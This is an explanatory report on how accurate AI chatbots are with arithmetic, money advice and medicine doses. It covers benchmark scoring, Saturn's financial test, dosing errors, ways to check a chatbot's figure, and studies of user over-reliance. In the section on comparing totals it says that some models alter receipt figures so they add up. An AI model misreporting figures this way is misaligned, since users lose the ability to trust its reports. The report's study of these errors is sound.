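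All of these figures might be explained by a marking program that could not read some replies, but checking this would require inspecting the replies. Marking errors usually count right answers as wrong and seldom the reverse, so the high scores are more trustworthy than the low ones. GPT-5.4's 96.8% is therefore good evidence that it can handle changed numbers, while Claude's 75.7% is only weak evidence that it can't.

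Gemini's arithmetic scores on NumericBench are similarly puzzling, at 77.0% with minimal reasoning and 77.2% with high reasoning, because extra reasoning helped it greatly with long numbers in Number Cookbook. Multiplication makes up a quarter of the original questions, and in 2025 Li and colleagues found that models did far worse on it than on the other three operations. A model that got almost every multiplication wrong and everything else right would score slightly over 75%. But written working should help with multiplication in particular, so Gemini may have lost some of these marks because of how it wrote its answers.

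Rounding may have caused a few more answers to be marked wrong. The numbers have three decimal places and the expected answers have two, so about one addition in ten ends in a 5 that has to be rounded up or down. If the benchmark's answers came from ordinary floating-point rounding, which turns 2.675 into 2.67, some of them would differ from what a person would write. This could affect only a few per cent of the questions.

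### Breaking a word problem into parts

*PyraMathBench* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) is designed to show where a model goes wrong. It contains 32,505 questions of 14 kinds, derived from 7,404 existing problems. For one word problem, a model may have to separately solve the whole thing, turn it into an equation, pick out the relevant numbers and calculate a given expression. If it fails the whole problem but gets the calculation right, the mistake was probably in reading the problem or setting it up.

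Numerical answers can earn partial credit. If y is the right answer and ŷ the model's, the score is

100 − 10,000 × |ŷ − y| / max(1, y, ŷ)

with a minimum of 0, and an error below 0.0001 gets full marks. For answers above 1, an error of 1% or more scores nothing. Someone who swaps two digits and writes 228.6 instead of 226.8 gets 21 points. For small numbers the formula is much too generous. If the right answer is 0.005 and the model gives 0.0005, it gets 55 points for an answer that is wrong by a factor of ten.

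The strongest models had similar arithmetic scores: 96.2 for DeepSeek-R1, 96.0 for GPT-4o and 95.1 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude scored highest on "unit conversion", with 82.7 compared with 69.7 for GPT-4o. On "number conversion", GPT-4o scored 83.8 and Claude 69.8.

These two task names are misleading. Ouyang and colleagues describe the tasks as converting between units and between number formats, but in their prompts they tell the model to identify the numbers it would need to solve the problem and, in the unit task, to ignore numbers without units. A sample answer in the instructions for the people who prepared the questions is "30 (square meters), 22 (meters)", copied from a problem about a garden. Claude's score of 82.7 therefore mostly reflects how well it selects relevant quantities, and does not mean that it gets about one conversion in six wrong. Atta-Duncan's experiment, in which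 models had to give totals in a different unit, is better evidence about conversion.

Qwen2.5-Math, a small model trained for mathematics, scored 95.1 on arithmetic but only 3.5 on the unit task. Ouyang and colleagues found that math-trained models often ignored instructions to extract information and solved the problem instead. That tendency probably explains much of this gap too.

### From test scores to everyday sums

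Yang and colleagues left out tools to test the model's own ability, so Number Cookbook scores don't apply to a chatbot that runs a program for its calculations. Tools can lower a score. When Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 a simple set of tools, its score on word problems fell from 91.1 to 82.8, partly because it often made requests the tools couldn't parse. A more flexible version, which accepted several notations and left easy calculations to the model, raised the score to 95.8.

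GPT-5.4's score of 40.2% on longer numbers is a poor guide to its accuracy on household sums. Its 76.6% on numbers of ordinary length is an average over tasks that few people ever give a chatbot, such as adding two numbers digit by digit while ignoring the carries, so it doesn't mean that the model would get a quarter of all bills wrong.

GPT-5.4's high score on GSM-Symbolic is more useful for estimating its errors on easy sums. The model got 3.2% of the problems wrong, including those it misread. If a problem takes four calculations on average, and an error in any of them makes the answer wrong, the model got at most about 0.8% of its calculations wrong. A household budget with 20 equally easy calculations would then contain a mistake at most about 15% of the time. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may well make fewer errors.

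## Numerical answers about money and health

GPT-5.4 probably gets fewer than one calculation in 100 wrong on school-level word problems. But when Saturn, a British technology company, asked 17 current models everyday money questions in 2026, more than half of the answers failed. The results are compatible because Saturn's test mostly measured something other than arithmetic.

### Saturn's test of 121 money questions

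Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) covers questions about pensions, tax, debt and savings. Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026) reports that Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions five times each, for a total of 10,890 answers. The averages exclude one retired model. The other 17 answered correctly 43% of the time. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%.

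The table adds figures from Saturn's press release, which appears in Actuarial Post's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time*.

| Models | Failed, all questions | Failed, hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 current models | 57% | 88% |
| Free models | 63% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5 with reasoning (best) | 39% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (worst) | 82% | 99% |

The hard questions had several parts and involved exact figures and tax rules that affect one another. The easy ones covered general financial knowledge. The models still failed 46% of the time on the easy questions, and none of those failures could have been arithmetic errors because the questions required no calculation.

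The average failure rate depends on which models Saturn chose. Judging by the rates for free and paid models, about ten of the 17 were free, and the average would have been lower if Saturn had tested more paid ones. But paying did not guarantee a better answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 73% of the time, the second-worst result. It was among the three best models in the test on financial spreadsheets, so the two tests seem to measure different skills.

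GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in free ChatGPT accounts, failed 58% of the time according to Actuarial Post, while Randall gives 56% for a version labelled "max". The label probably means a higher level of reasoning. If so, the extra reasoning made little difference here, though it helped Gemini 3 a great deal with long numbers.

### How all-or-nothing marking works

For each question, Saturn listed the figures, rules, warnings and deadlines that a good answer must contain. An answer passed only if it had all of them. An answer that gave the right figure but left out a required deadline failed, just as a completely wrong answer did.

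Under this rule, an answer can be mostly right and still be likely to fail, because small risks of error add up, as they do with the carries in a long sum. In an invented example, a model that got each required point right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 53% of questions with six points but only 12% of those with 20. Saturn's models scored 54% on easy questions and 12% on hard ones. A fall this steep could occur even if the models were equally accurate on every point, as long as the hard questions required many more points.

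Strict marking is reasonable for some money questions. A person who learns how to claim a tax refund but not the deadline may lose the whole refund. But a 57% failure rate doesn't mean 57% of the figures in the answers were wrong.

### Why the answers failed

Randall gives the share of Saturn's failures that were of each of four kinds. The last row of the table is the remainder, and the last column is each share multiplied by the overall failure rate of 57%.

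| Reason for failure | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10.5% |
| Incomplete in another way | 37.1% | 21.1% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Everything else | 36.1% | 20.6% |

Omissions make up 55.5% of the failures. If Saturn had not counted omissions as failures, and those answers had no other faults, about 75% of answers would have passed instead of 43%.

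The press release mentions calculation errors, but neither it nor Randall gives a share for them. If Saturn put each failed answer into a single category, calculation errors make up at most 36.1% of failures, or about one in five of all answers. The true share is probably well below that, since this remainder also includes ordinary factual mistakes and any other faults. But Saturn may have counted an incomplete answer with a wrong sum only as incomplete, so the number of answers containing a calculation error could be higher.

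The costly examples in the press release are all about rules or judgement:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 made a mistake about pension tax that could have led to a charge of £17,500.
- Claude invented a rule that graduates who move abroad can stop repaying their student loans.
- A Gemini model told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score, when it could.
- Some models advised people in debt to pay off the highest-interest debt first, ahead of rent and council tax.

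Correct arithmetic can support bad advice. Suppose someone owes £1,000 on a credit card at 2% interest a month and £1,000 in council tax, which carries no interest. Paying the card first saves £20 in the first month, and a calculator would give the same figure. But the calculation leaves out the legal action and bailiff visits that unpaid council tax can lead to.

### Saturn's interest in the result

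Saturn sells AI software to financial advisers and, according to Randall, serves more than 750 advice firms. Professional Adviser's *Saturn targets £800 advice journey with AI operating system* (2026) reported in July that Saturn planned to launch a new system for these firms in September, the month it published the study. Evidence that general chatbots give poor advice helps Saturn sell a specialised product. This is no reason to think Saturn made up the results, but it also chose the questions and decided what a passing answer had to contain.

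MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports a more favourable finding by Taha Choukhmane, that following AI advice would bring people's saving, spending and investing closer to the recommendations of standard economic models. The advice still had weaknesses, such as adjusting spending poorly after a change in income. Saturn compared each answer with a complete one, while Choukhmane's finding is about improvement on what people already do, so advice that omits a deadline could fail Saturn's test and still be an improvement.

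### Marking the method and the arithmetic separately

A small test from the news site Mind Matters (2025) separates errors of method from errors of arithmetic more clearly. In March 2025, four models answered 12 financial questions. An answer got no marks if the financial analysis was wrong, half a mark if only the arithmetic was wrong, and a full mark if both were right.

Each model's total score limits how often it could have chosen the wrong method. ChatGPT-4o's 5 points, for instance, could come from five perfect answers, ten answers with only the arithmetic wrong, or a mix of the two. It therefore chose the right method between five and ten times, and the wrong one between two and seven times.

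| Model | Score out of 12 | Answers with the wrong analysis |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 5.0 | 2 to 7 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 4.0 | 4 to 8 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 3.0 | 6 to 9 |
| Gemini 2 | 1.5 | 9 or 10 |

Altogether, the analysis was wrong in between 21 and 34 of the 48 answers. Between one and 27 answers were wrong only because of the arithmetic. These ranges are too wide to show which problem was more common overall, but for Gemini it was clearly the analysis.

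The models rarely allowed for the time value of money: a payment now is worth more than the same payment later, because the money can earn interest. At 4% a year, £1,000 due in five years is worth 1,000 / 1.04^5, or about £822, today. A model that skips this calculation and compares the £1,000 directly with £900 today makes no arithmetic error, but it will choose the later payment even though the earlier one is worth more.

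Mind Matters also found that the four models often got even simple calculations wrong. Companies have since replaced all of them, and many current chatbots can run a program for the arithmetic. This finding is therefore probably out of date, but running a program would not supply a step missing from the analysis.

Sip and Craig (2025), writing for the budgeting app Cleo, describe a widely used model that used bank records to total a user's bills for the previous month and gave a figure of over $28,000, when the bills came to just over $3,000. The answer is about nine times the correct figure, so a misplaced decimal point does not explain it. The model may have added up several months or counted payments that were not bills. In either case, it would have chosen the wrong numbers but could have added them correctly. Cleo sells a rival to general chatbots for this kind of question, so it had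 good reason to publicise a large error.

### Outdated figures and the wrong country's rules

Some wrong figures are factual errors that the model made before any calculation. The British consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health and travel to six AI tools. Its *Can you trust AI* lists the allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts, among the things that tools got wrong. Incomplete answers were another recurring fault, as in Saturn's study.

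Meta AI had the lowest overall score, 55 out of 100. Which? combined experts' ratings of accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility into this score, so it is not the share of answers that were right. Google objected that another Which? test, on money questions alone, appeared to rest on just 15 queries. With 15 questions, one answer can change a model's accuracy by almost seven percentage points.

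*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found similar problems. The charity asked chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* reports that five models were tested. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also gave rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere.

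The questions were about public life, but the same mistake can have a large effect on a household calculation. One example is a person in Scotland who earned £50,000 in the 2025–26 tax year and had the standard tax-free allowance.

| Part of the salary | Scottish rate | Tax |
|---|---|---|
| First £12,570 | 0% | £0 |
| Next £2,827 | 19% | £537.13 |
| Next £12,094 | 20% | £2,418.80 |
| Next £16,171 | 21% | £3,395.91 |
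| Last £6,338 | 42% | £2,661.96 |
| Total | | £9,013.80 |

In England, the rate on everything above the allowance would be 20%, which gives 37,430 × 0.2 = £7,486. If a chatbot used the English rates and multiplied correctly, its answer would be £1,527.80 too low. If it used the Scottish rates but swapped two digits in the total, writing £9,031.80 instead of £9,013.80, its answer would be only £18 too high.

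A tax program can also apply the wrong rates, but it needs a value for the taxpayer's country before it can calculate, whereas a chatbot can give an answer without being told whether the taxpayer lives in Scotland.

### Answers that change from day to day

Full Fact repeated its questions daily, partly to see whether the answers stayed the same. It found clear inconsistencies in a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. An answer can change because tokens are chosen partly at random, because the chatbot finds a different web page, or because the company updates the model. Daily testing of consumer chatbots does not easily separate these causes.

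Saturn also asked each question five times, but its average pass rate of 43% could reflect very different levels of consistency. The models might always pass the same 43% of the questions and fail the rest, in which case asking again wouldn't help a user. Or they might have a 43% chance of passing any question on each run, in which case they would pass all five runs on only 0.43^5, or about 1.5%, of the questions. Their answers would then often disagree, which would at least warn the user. The truth is probably somewhere in between, since the models did much better on some questions than on others.

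Even leading models do not answer every easy question correctly every time. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that the best model scored 92.4% on Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of this. That means it got about one easy question in 13 wrong at least once. The score isn't specific to arithmetic, so it is not an error rate for sums.

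### A dangerously high dose

In medicine, a wrong figure can do serious harm, and a wrong dose may look like a calculation error when it is not. The maker of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, claims that almost two-thirds of doctors in the United States actively use it. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study in which Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found mistakes in the tool's dosing advice for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, the tool summarised research that did not apply.

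The second error fairly clearly came from using the wrong evidence, and no calculation was involved. But the size of a dose is not enough to show how it went wrong. A tool could multiply incorrectly, miscopy a correct figure, or accurately report a dose meant for a different condition or kind of patient. The case is therefore good evidence that a specialised medical tool can recommend a dangerous dose, but not that it is bad at arithmetic. Two errors are also weak evidence of how often such mistakes occur.

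A dose calculation for an invented medicine shows how the possible causes differ. Suppose a child weighs 18 kilograms (about 40 pounds) and the instructions are to give 15 milligrams per kilogram a day, split into three equal doses. The daily amount is 18 × 15 = 270 milligrams, so each dose is 90 milligrams. If the liquid contains 30 milligrams per millilitre, each dose is 3 millilitres.

| Mistake | Kind of error | Each dose | Compared with the right dose |
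|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 90 mg (3 ml) | |
| Copies 90 as 96 | Transcription | 96 mg (3.2 ml) | 1.07 times |
| Treats 40 pounds as 40 kilograms | Unit | 200 mg (6.7 ml) | 2.2 times |
| Gives the daily amount three times a day | Misread source | 270 mg (9 ml) | 3 times |
| Moves the decimal point right | Power-of-ten | 900 mg (30 ml) | 10 times |
| Moves the decimal point left | Power-of-ten | 9 mg (0.3 ml) | One tenth |

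If the decimal point were one place too far to the right, the child would get more than three days' medicine in a single dose. If it were one place too far to the left, each dose would be a tenth of what it should be, and the illness might go untreated. How much harm either mistake does depends on the medicine. Some medicines have a wide safety margin, while for others even twice the right dose is dangerous.

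A parent might hesitate before giving a small child 30 millilitres of medicine, which is about six teaspoons. The other overdoses are easier to miss. Nine millilitres, for example, is an ordinary amount of liquid medicine, and every multiplication behind it is correct.

### Converting blood test results

Blood test results raise a different problem, because the conversion factor depends on the substance. American laboratories usually report blood sugar and cholesterol in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and British ones in millimoles per litre (mmol/L). The first unit measures mass and the second counts molecules. Since a litre is ten decilitres, the conversion is

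mmol/L = 10 × (mg/dL) / M

where M is the mass of one millimole in milligrams. It is about 180 for glucose, the sugar in blood, and 387 for cholesterol, whose molecules are heavier. In practice, people divide a glucose result by 18 and a cholesterol result by 38.7.

| Result | Correct conversion | With the other substance's factor |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose, 90 mg/dL | 5.0 mmol/L | 2.3 mmol/L |
| Cholesterol, 200 mg/dL | 5.2 mmol/L | 11.1 mmol/L |

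A glucose level of 5.0 is normal, but 2.3 is low enough to need urgent treatment. As with the US and British gallons, the arithmetic is correct in both columns, and the only error is the conversion factor.

Mistral Small 4's tendency to keep a number and change only its unit would also be serious here. If a chatbot turned 5.0 mmol/L of glucose into 5.0 mg/dL, the result would be too low by a factor of 18. Checking the position of the decimal point would not reveal the mistake, because 18 is not a power of ten.

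## Checking a chatbot's number

A person can check a chatbot's figure in several ways, but every check takes time and misses some kinds of error. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and whether anyone would notice it otherwise.

### Why a rare silent error can cost more

A tool that fails less often can still do more harm if its errors go unnoticed. If a tool shows an error message on one sum in 20, a user doing 200 sums will see about ten errors and, at 30 seconds per retry, spend about five minutes on them. If another tool gives a plausible wrong figure on one sum in 200, the same user will get only about one error, but nothing prompts a retry, so the wrong figure may end up in a payment or an order.

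Someone who checked every answer from the silent tool would also find nothing wrong 199 times out of 200, and might understandably stop checking.

Suppose each of the 40 figures in a household budget has a 0.5% chance of being wrong. This rate is an assumption, though it is close to the upper limit of 0.8% per calculation that GPT-5.4's score on easy word problems suggested. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 figures are right is 0.995^40, or about 82%, so the chance of at least one error is about 18%. Real errors may cluster, for example when a model skips a row in a table and misplaces every figure after it. At the same average error rate, clustering makes an error-free budget more likely, but a budget with errors contains more of them on average.

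### A recipe, a budget and a medicine dose

A check saves more than it costs if

n × p × d × L > c

where n is the number of figures, p the chance that each is wrong, d the share of errors the check would catch, L the loss from an error that nobody catches, and c the cost of the check. The table uses invented losses, an error rate of 0.5% per figure, and a value of £15 an hour for the user's time.

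| | Recipe | Budget | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 1 | 40 | 1 |
| Loss from an uncaught error | £6 | £40 | £20,000 |
| Expected loss without a check | 3p | £8 | £100 |
| Time for a check | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Cost of a check | 25p | £2.50 | 50p |
| Share of errors it must catch | Never worthwhile | 31% | 0.5% |

Even a perfect check of the recipe would cost more than it saves, and a cook may notice that the dough is too wet without one. A ten-minute check of the budget is worthwhile if it catches about a third of the errors. A perfect check of the dose would pay for itself even if only one figure in 40,000 were wrong. Money is a poor measure of harm to a patient, but the benefit of checking the dose would still far exceed the cost if the amounts were very different.

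If a check cannot catch the kind of error that occurred, d in the formula is zero and the time spent on the check is wasted, however serious the error.

### Experiments with faulty calculators

Experiments suggest that people often miss wrong numbers when they aren't deliberately checking for them. In *When calculators lie*, LaCour, Cantú and Davis (2019) gave students mathematics problems and an on-screen calculator that showed wrong answers to some of them. The researchers counted a student as suspicious if the student retyped the calculation or entered the right answer instead of the calculator's.

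In the first study, the calculator added 15% to two answers for 120 students. One problem asked for the age in 1994 of a person born in 1942, and the calculator showed 60 instead of 52. Of the 94 students who used it, 20 (21%) became suspicious. The other problem was to divide 6,766 by 12, which some students saw as the price of a college credit hour. The calculator showed 648 instead of 563.83, and only 8 of 109 students (7%) became suspicious. At the end, four of the 120 students reported that something was wrong with the calculator.

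The second study, with another 120 students, used errors of 120%, which made the person's age about 114. This time 61% of calculator users became suspicious, but only 15% were suspicious of the division answer, which was more than twice the correct one. The calculator also gave 3.45 for 0.5 × 0.9, which is impossible because both numbers are below 1, and about a quarter of users became suspicious.

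Students with better number skills noticed more errors. Putting a problem in everyday terms also helped when the errors were larger, probably because people know how old a grandmother can be but can't judge a bare subtraction the same way. In a third study, LaCour and colleagues offered top performers the chance to win a gift card. Participants scored higher on other questions but did not clearly become more suspicious.

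These students had good reason to trust a calculator, and little depended on their answers. People may be warier of a chatbot, or more careful when their own money is at stake. But the experiments show that people can miss a large error when they have no expectation of what the answer should be.

### Experiments with wrong answers from AI

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars based on their ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine and others used a search tool built on GPT-3.5. On the last pair, the tool tended to give one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large car look small. Only 47% of the tool's users chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search. Nobody who received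 the abnormally low figure asked about it again, and the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the researchers coloured a measurement red when the model had given its token a probability of 50% or less. On a question that often produced a wrong figure, the share of people who chose the right car rose from 26% without colours to between 53% and 58% with them. Many people saw the warning and asked a follow-up question. The experiment shows that people respond to a specific warning, but it doesn't show that low probabilities reveal most errors, because the researchers had picked a question on which the model was both wrong and unsure.

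General warnings seem to work less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed research on whether people doubt, check and rely on AI answers. It found that notices saying a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Links to sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations sometimes increased it. This suggests that written working, which may improve a model's arithmetic, may also make a wrong answer more convincing. None of the studies compared kinds of content, so it is unclear whether people are more careful with numbers than with other claims.

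A warning can also put people off good advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, then answer again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the jar ranged from much too low to much too high. They tested a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left people to work out the answer themselves. These measures reduced reliance on bad advice, but mostly by reducing reliance on all advice, and none made people better at telling good estimates from bad ones.

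A chatbot's wrong answers can leave people worse off than having no chatbot. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, using problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In a well-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. One group worked alone, while another could consult a chatbot that gave either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that people did better when the chatbot was right and significantly worse when it was wrong.

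Surveys also suggest that checking is uncommon. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users said they verified AI content, and another in which 66% of employees relied on it without checking. These surveys don't measure how often people check a figure that matters to them.

### Which errors each check catches

Suppose someone wants to carpet a 14-foot by 11-foot room, and the carpet costs £18 a square metre. A foot is 0.3048 metres, so the area is 14 × 11 × 0.3048² ≈ 14.31 square metres and the carpet costs £257.53.

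| Mistake | Kind of error | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slips in the last multiplication | Arithmetic | £247.53 |
| Reads 11 feet as 17 | Transcription | £398.00 |
| Multiplies by 0.3048 only once | Unit | £844.91 |
| Moves the decimal point | Power-of-ten | £2,575.27 |

The next table shows how well six checks deal with each kind of error, and with wrong facts such as an outdated carpet price.

| Check | Arithmetic | Transcription | Unit | Power-of-ten | Wrong fact |
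|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size | If large | If large | If large | Usually | If large |
| Follow the units | No | No | Usually | Sometimes | No |
| Redo the sum from the original figures | Yes | Yes | Only with the right conversion | Yes | No |
| Ask for code | Usually | No | Sometimes | Usually | No |
| Compare with the source | No | Yes | If the source gives units | In copied figures | If the source is right |
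| Ask again | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |

An estimate takes a few seconds. The room is a little over 4 metres by 3, so its area is at least 12 square metres. At nearly £20 a square metre, the carpet should cost roughly £250. That rules out £844.91 and £2,575.27 and casts doubt on £398, but £247.53 looks fine. In an example from *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025), a small model added 771, 611, 505 and 758 pounds of flour and got 2,745 instead of 2,645. Rounding each number to the nearest hundred gives 2,700, which is closer to the wrong answer. An estimate will therefore usually catch a misplaced decimal point, but it can easily miss a wrong digit.

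Following the units means writing them beside every number and cancelling them like factors in a fraction. If the chatbot converts square feet to square metres by multiplying by 0.3048 only once, the calculation is feet × feet × (metres per foot), which leaves feet × metres instead of square metres. The same check would catch the error in the boards that came to 3,630 metres, because the multiplication gives centimetres. But it can't detect a factor with the wrong value. The factors for glucose and cholesterol both convert milligrams to millimoles, so the units cancel even if the chatbot uses the wrong one.

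A calculator will catch an arithmetic error if the person types the sum correctly, but it won't catch a wrong figure copied from the chatbot's working. Someone who copies 14 × 11 × 0.3048 × 18 will get £844.91 again and may take this as confirmation. Redoing the calculation from the tape measure and the price list also catches misread figures. If the two results differ, the mistake may be the person's own, but another attempt will usually show which is correct.

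Asking the chatbot to use code addresses arithmetic errors, but the code can still contain the wrong numbers or conversion factors. The user should check that the code ran, because a chatbot can write code without running it.

For a list of figures taken from a document, comparing each one with the source is the most direct check. It also takes the longest, so bookkeepers often start with the total. If two neighbouring digits a and b are swapped, the total changes by

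(10a + b) − (10b + a) = 9(a − b)

or by that amount times a power of ten. A difference that divides evenly by 9 therefore hints at swapped digits. For example, copying 4,718.36 as 4,781.36 adds 63, which is 9 × 7. A decimal point one place too far to the right also produces a multiple of 9, because 10x − x = 9x, counted in pence. About one random difference in nine does too, so this is only a clue. A matching total is not proof either, since some models alter figures on receipts to make them add up.

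Having the chatbot do the comparison may make errors harder to catch. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers and found that people detected errors less well with a language model's explanation than with the source document or extracts from it. People given the explanation accepted more of the answers, though they did not report trusting it more.

### Asking again

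Asking the question again helps only if errors vary randomly between attempts, because two attempts are then unlikely to produce the same wrong number. A new conversation is better than a follow-up question, because a follow-up includes the old answer in its context.

Atta-Duncan tested whether disagreement between answers reveals errors. The experiment gave 120 of the word problems to the same five systems and compared two ways of asking each question three times. One method changed only the wording, and the other changed only how the quantities were written, for example as fractions or in smaller units. Each system ran at two randomness settings, so each method produced 1,200 sets of three answers. The final answer was the one that at least two replies gave, or normally the first if all three differed.

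| | New wording | Rewritten quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Sets of three answers | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Sets with a disagreement | 15 | 122 |
| Final answer wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Final answer right (false alarm) | 15 | 121 |

Rewriting the quantities raised an alarm in about one set in ten, but only one of the 122 alarms involved a wrong final answer. The answers were right whenever all three agreed.

The experiment had almost no errors to find, because the systems seldom got the original problems wrong and a single wrong reply could not change the result if the other two were right. Some of the false alarms probably flagged real mistakes in a single reply. Mistral, for instance, got many of the problems with smaller units wrong, but its other two replies could outvote the wrong one. Atta-Duncan concludes that the results do not support rewriting quantities as a check, but also that they cannot show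 which method is better when errors are more common.

Asking a chatbot to repeat an easy sum in different units usually makes the question harder, so a different answer doesn't show that the first was wrong. When the two answers disagree, it is better to use a calculator than to ask a third time.

### Signs of an error inside the model

Sun and colleagues looked for signs of arithmetic errors in the internal values of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, as it did three-digit sums with totals below 1,000. One probe read the first digit of the answer the model was about to write, and another read the first digit of the right answer. Both were right more than 90% of the time, even on sums the model got wrong. A detector can therefore flag a sum when the two digits differ. The best detectors, including some that predicted errors directly, were right about 95% of the time.

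That figure comes from a test set in which about half the answers were wrong. In normal use the model got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong, or about 1%. If a detector correctly classifies 95% of right answers and 95% of wrong ones, then in 10,000 sums it will flag 99 of the 104 errors, but also about 495 of the 9,896 right answers. As in the agreement experiment, most of the alarms would be false because errors are rare, and only about one in six would be real.

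Errors were harder to detect in longer working. Detection accuracy was 80% to 90% when the model wrote each step as an equation and at most 72% when it wrote freely. A detector was also tested on 685 steps from word problems, again with many errors by design, and flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The researchers then told the model that the flagged step looked suspicious and had it try again. It corrected 21 of the 178 wrong steps (11.8%) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. Telling the model that the step was "definitely wrong" worked slightly less well.

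This only weakly supports asking a chatbot whether it is sure, although larger models may correct themselves more often. Users of a commercial chatbot can't see its internal values, so only the company could build such a detector into the product. The chatbot could then send doubtful sums to a calculator, and a false alarm would only lead to an unnecessary calculation.

### What chatbot makers advise

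OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists code execution as a tool that "enables accurate calculations". It also warns that ChatGPT can give a wrong answer with high confidence, and tells users to verify data and check important information.

Microsoft gave stricter advice for a feature that put a language model inside spreadsheet formulas. Microsoft's *COPILOT Function* told users to avoid the feature for numerical calculations, looking up data in a workbook and financial reporting, and to use ordinary formulas such as SUM for anything that had to be accurate or repeatable. It also warned that results could change over time even with the same inputs. The feature never left preview. Windows Central's *Microsoft is ditching the COPILOT function in Excel before it even launches* quotes Microsoft's notice that the feature would be unavailable from 14 September 2026, while the Copilot side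 pane would remain.

Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* advises users not to treat Claude as a single source of truth and to scrutinise high-stakes advice. It does not mention calculations.

### When checking costs more than it saves

A good reason not to check every answer is that checking can take more time than the chatbot saves. In the car experiment, people took 1.6 minutes per choice with the language model and 3.4 minutes with ordinary search, and they were about equally accurate on the four routine choices. Someone who used the model and then repeated the work with a search engine would need about five minutes per choice, which is longer than using search alone.

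The case for not checking is stronger for short sums when the chatbot can run code. If running code cuts the error rate to one calculation in 10,000, a budget with 20 calculations would have an expected loss of 8p, at the same £40 per error as before. Even a one-minute check would cost three times as much. People also make mistakes when they check, and may replace a right answer with a wrong one.

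The assumed error rate is the weak point, because Bie and colleagues gave no figure for the errors that remained when the chatbot used code. The rate also covers only arithmetic errors, not a misread price, the wrong type of gallon or an outdated tax band. When the chatbot runs code, redoing the sum is therefore the check a user can most easily skip, and the time is better spent checking the figures and conversion factors that went into it.

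Checking a medicine dose means comparing the patient's weight, the amount per kilogram and the strength of the liquid that the chatbot used with the label or the prescription, or asking a pharmacist. Redoing the multiplication would not reveal that the chatbot had used the instructions for a different medicine.
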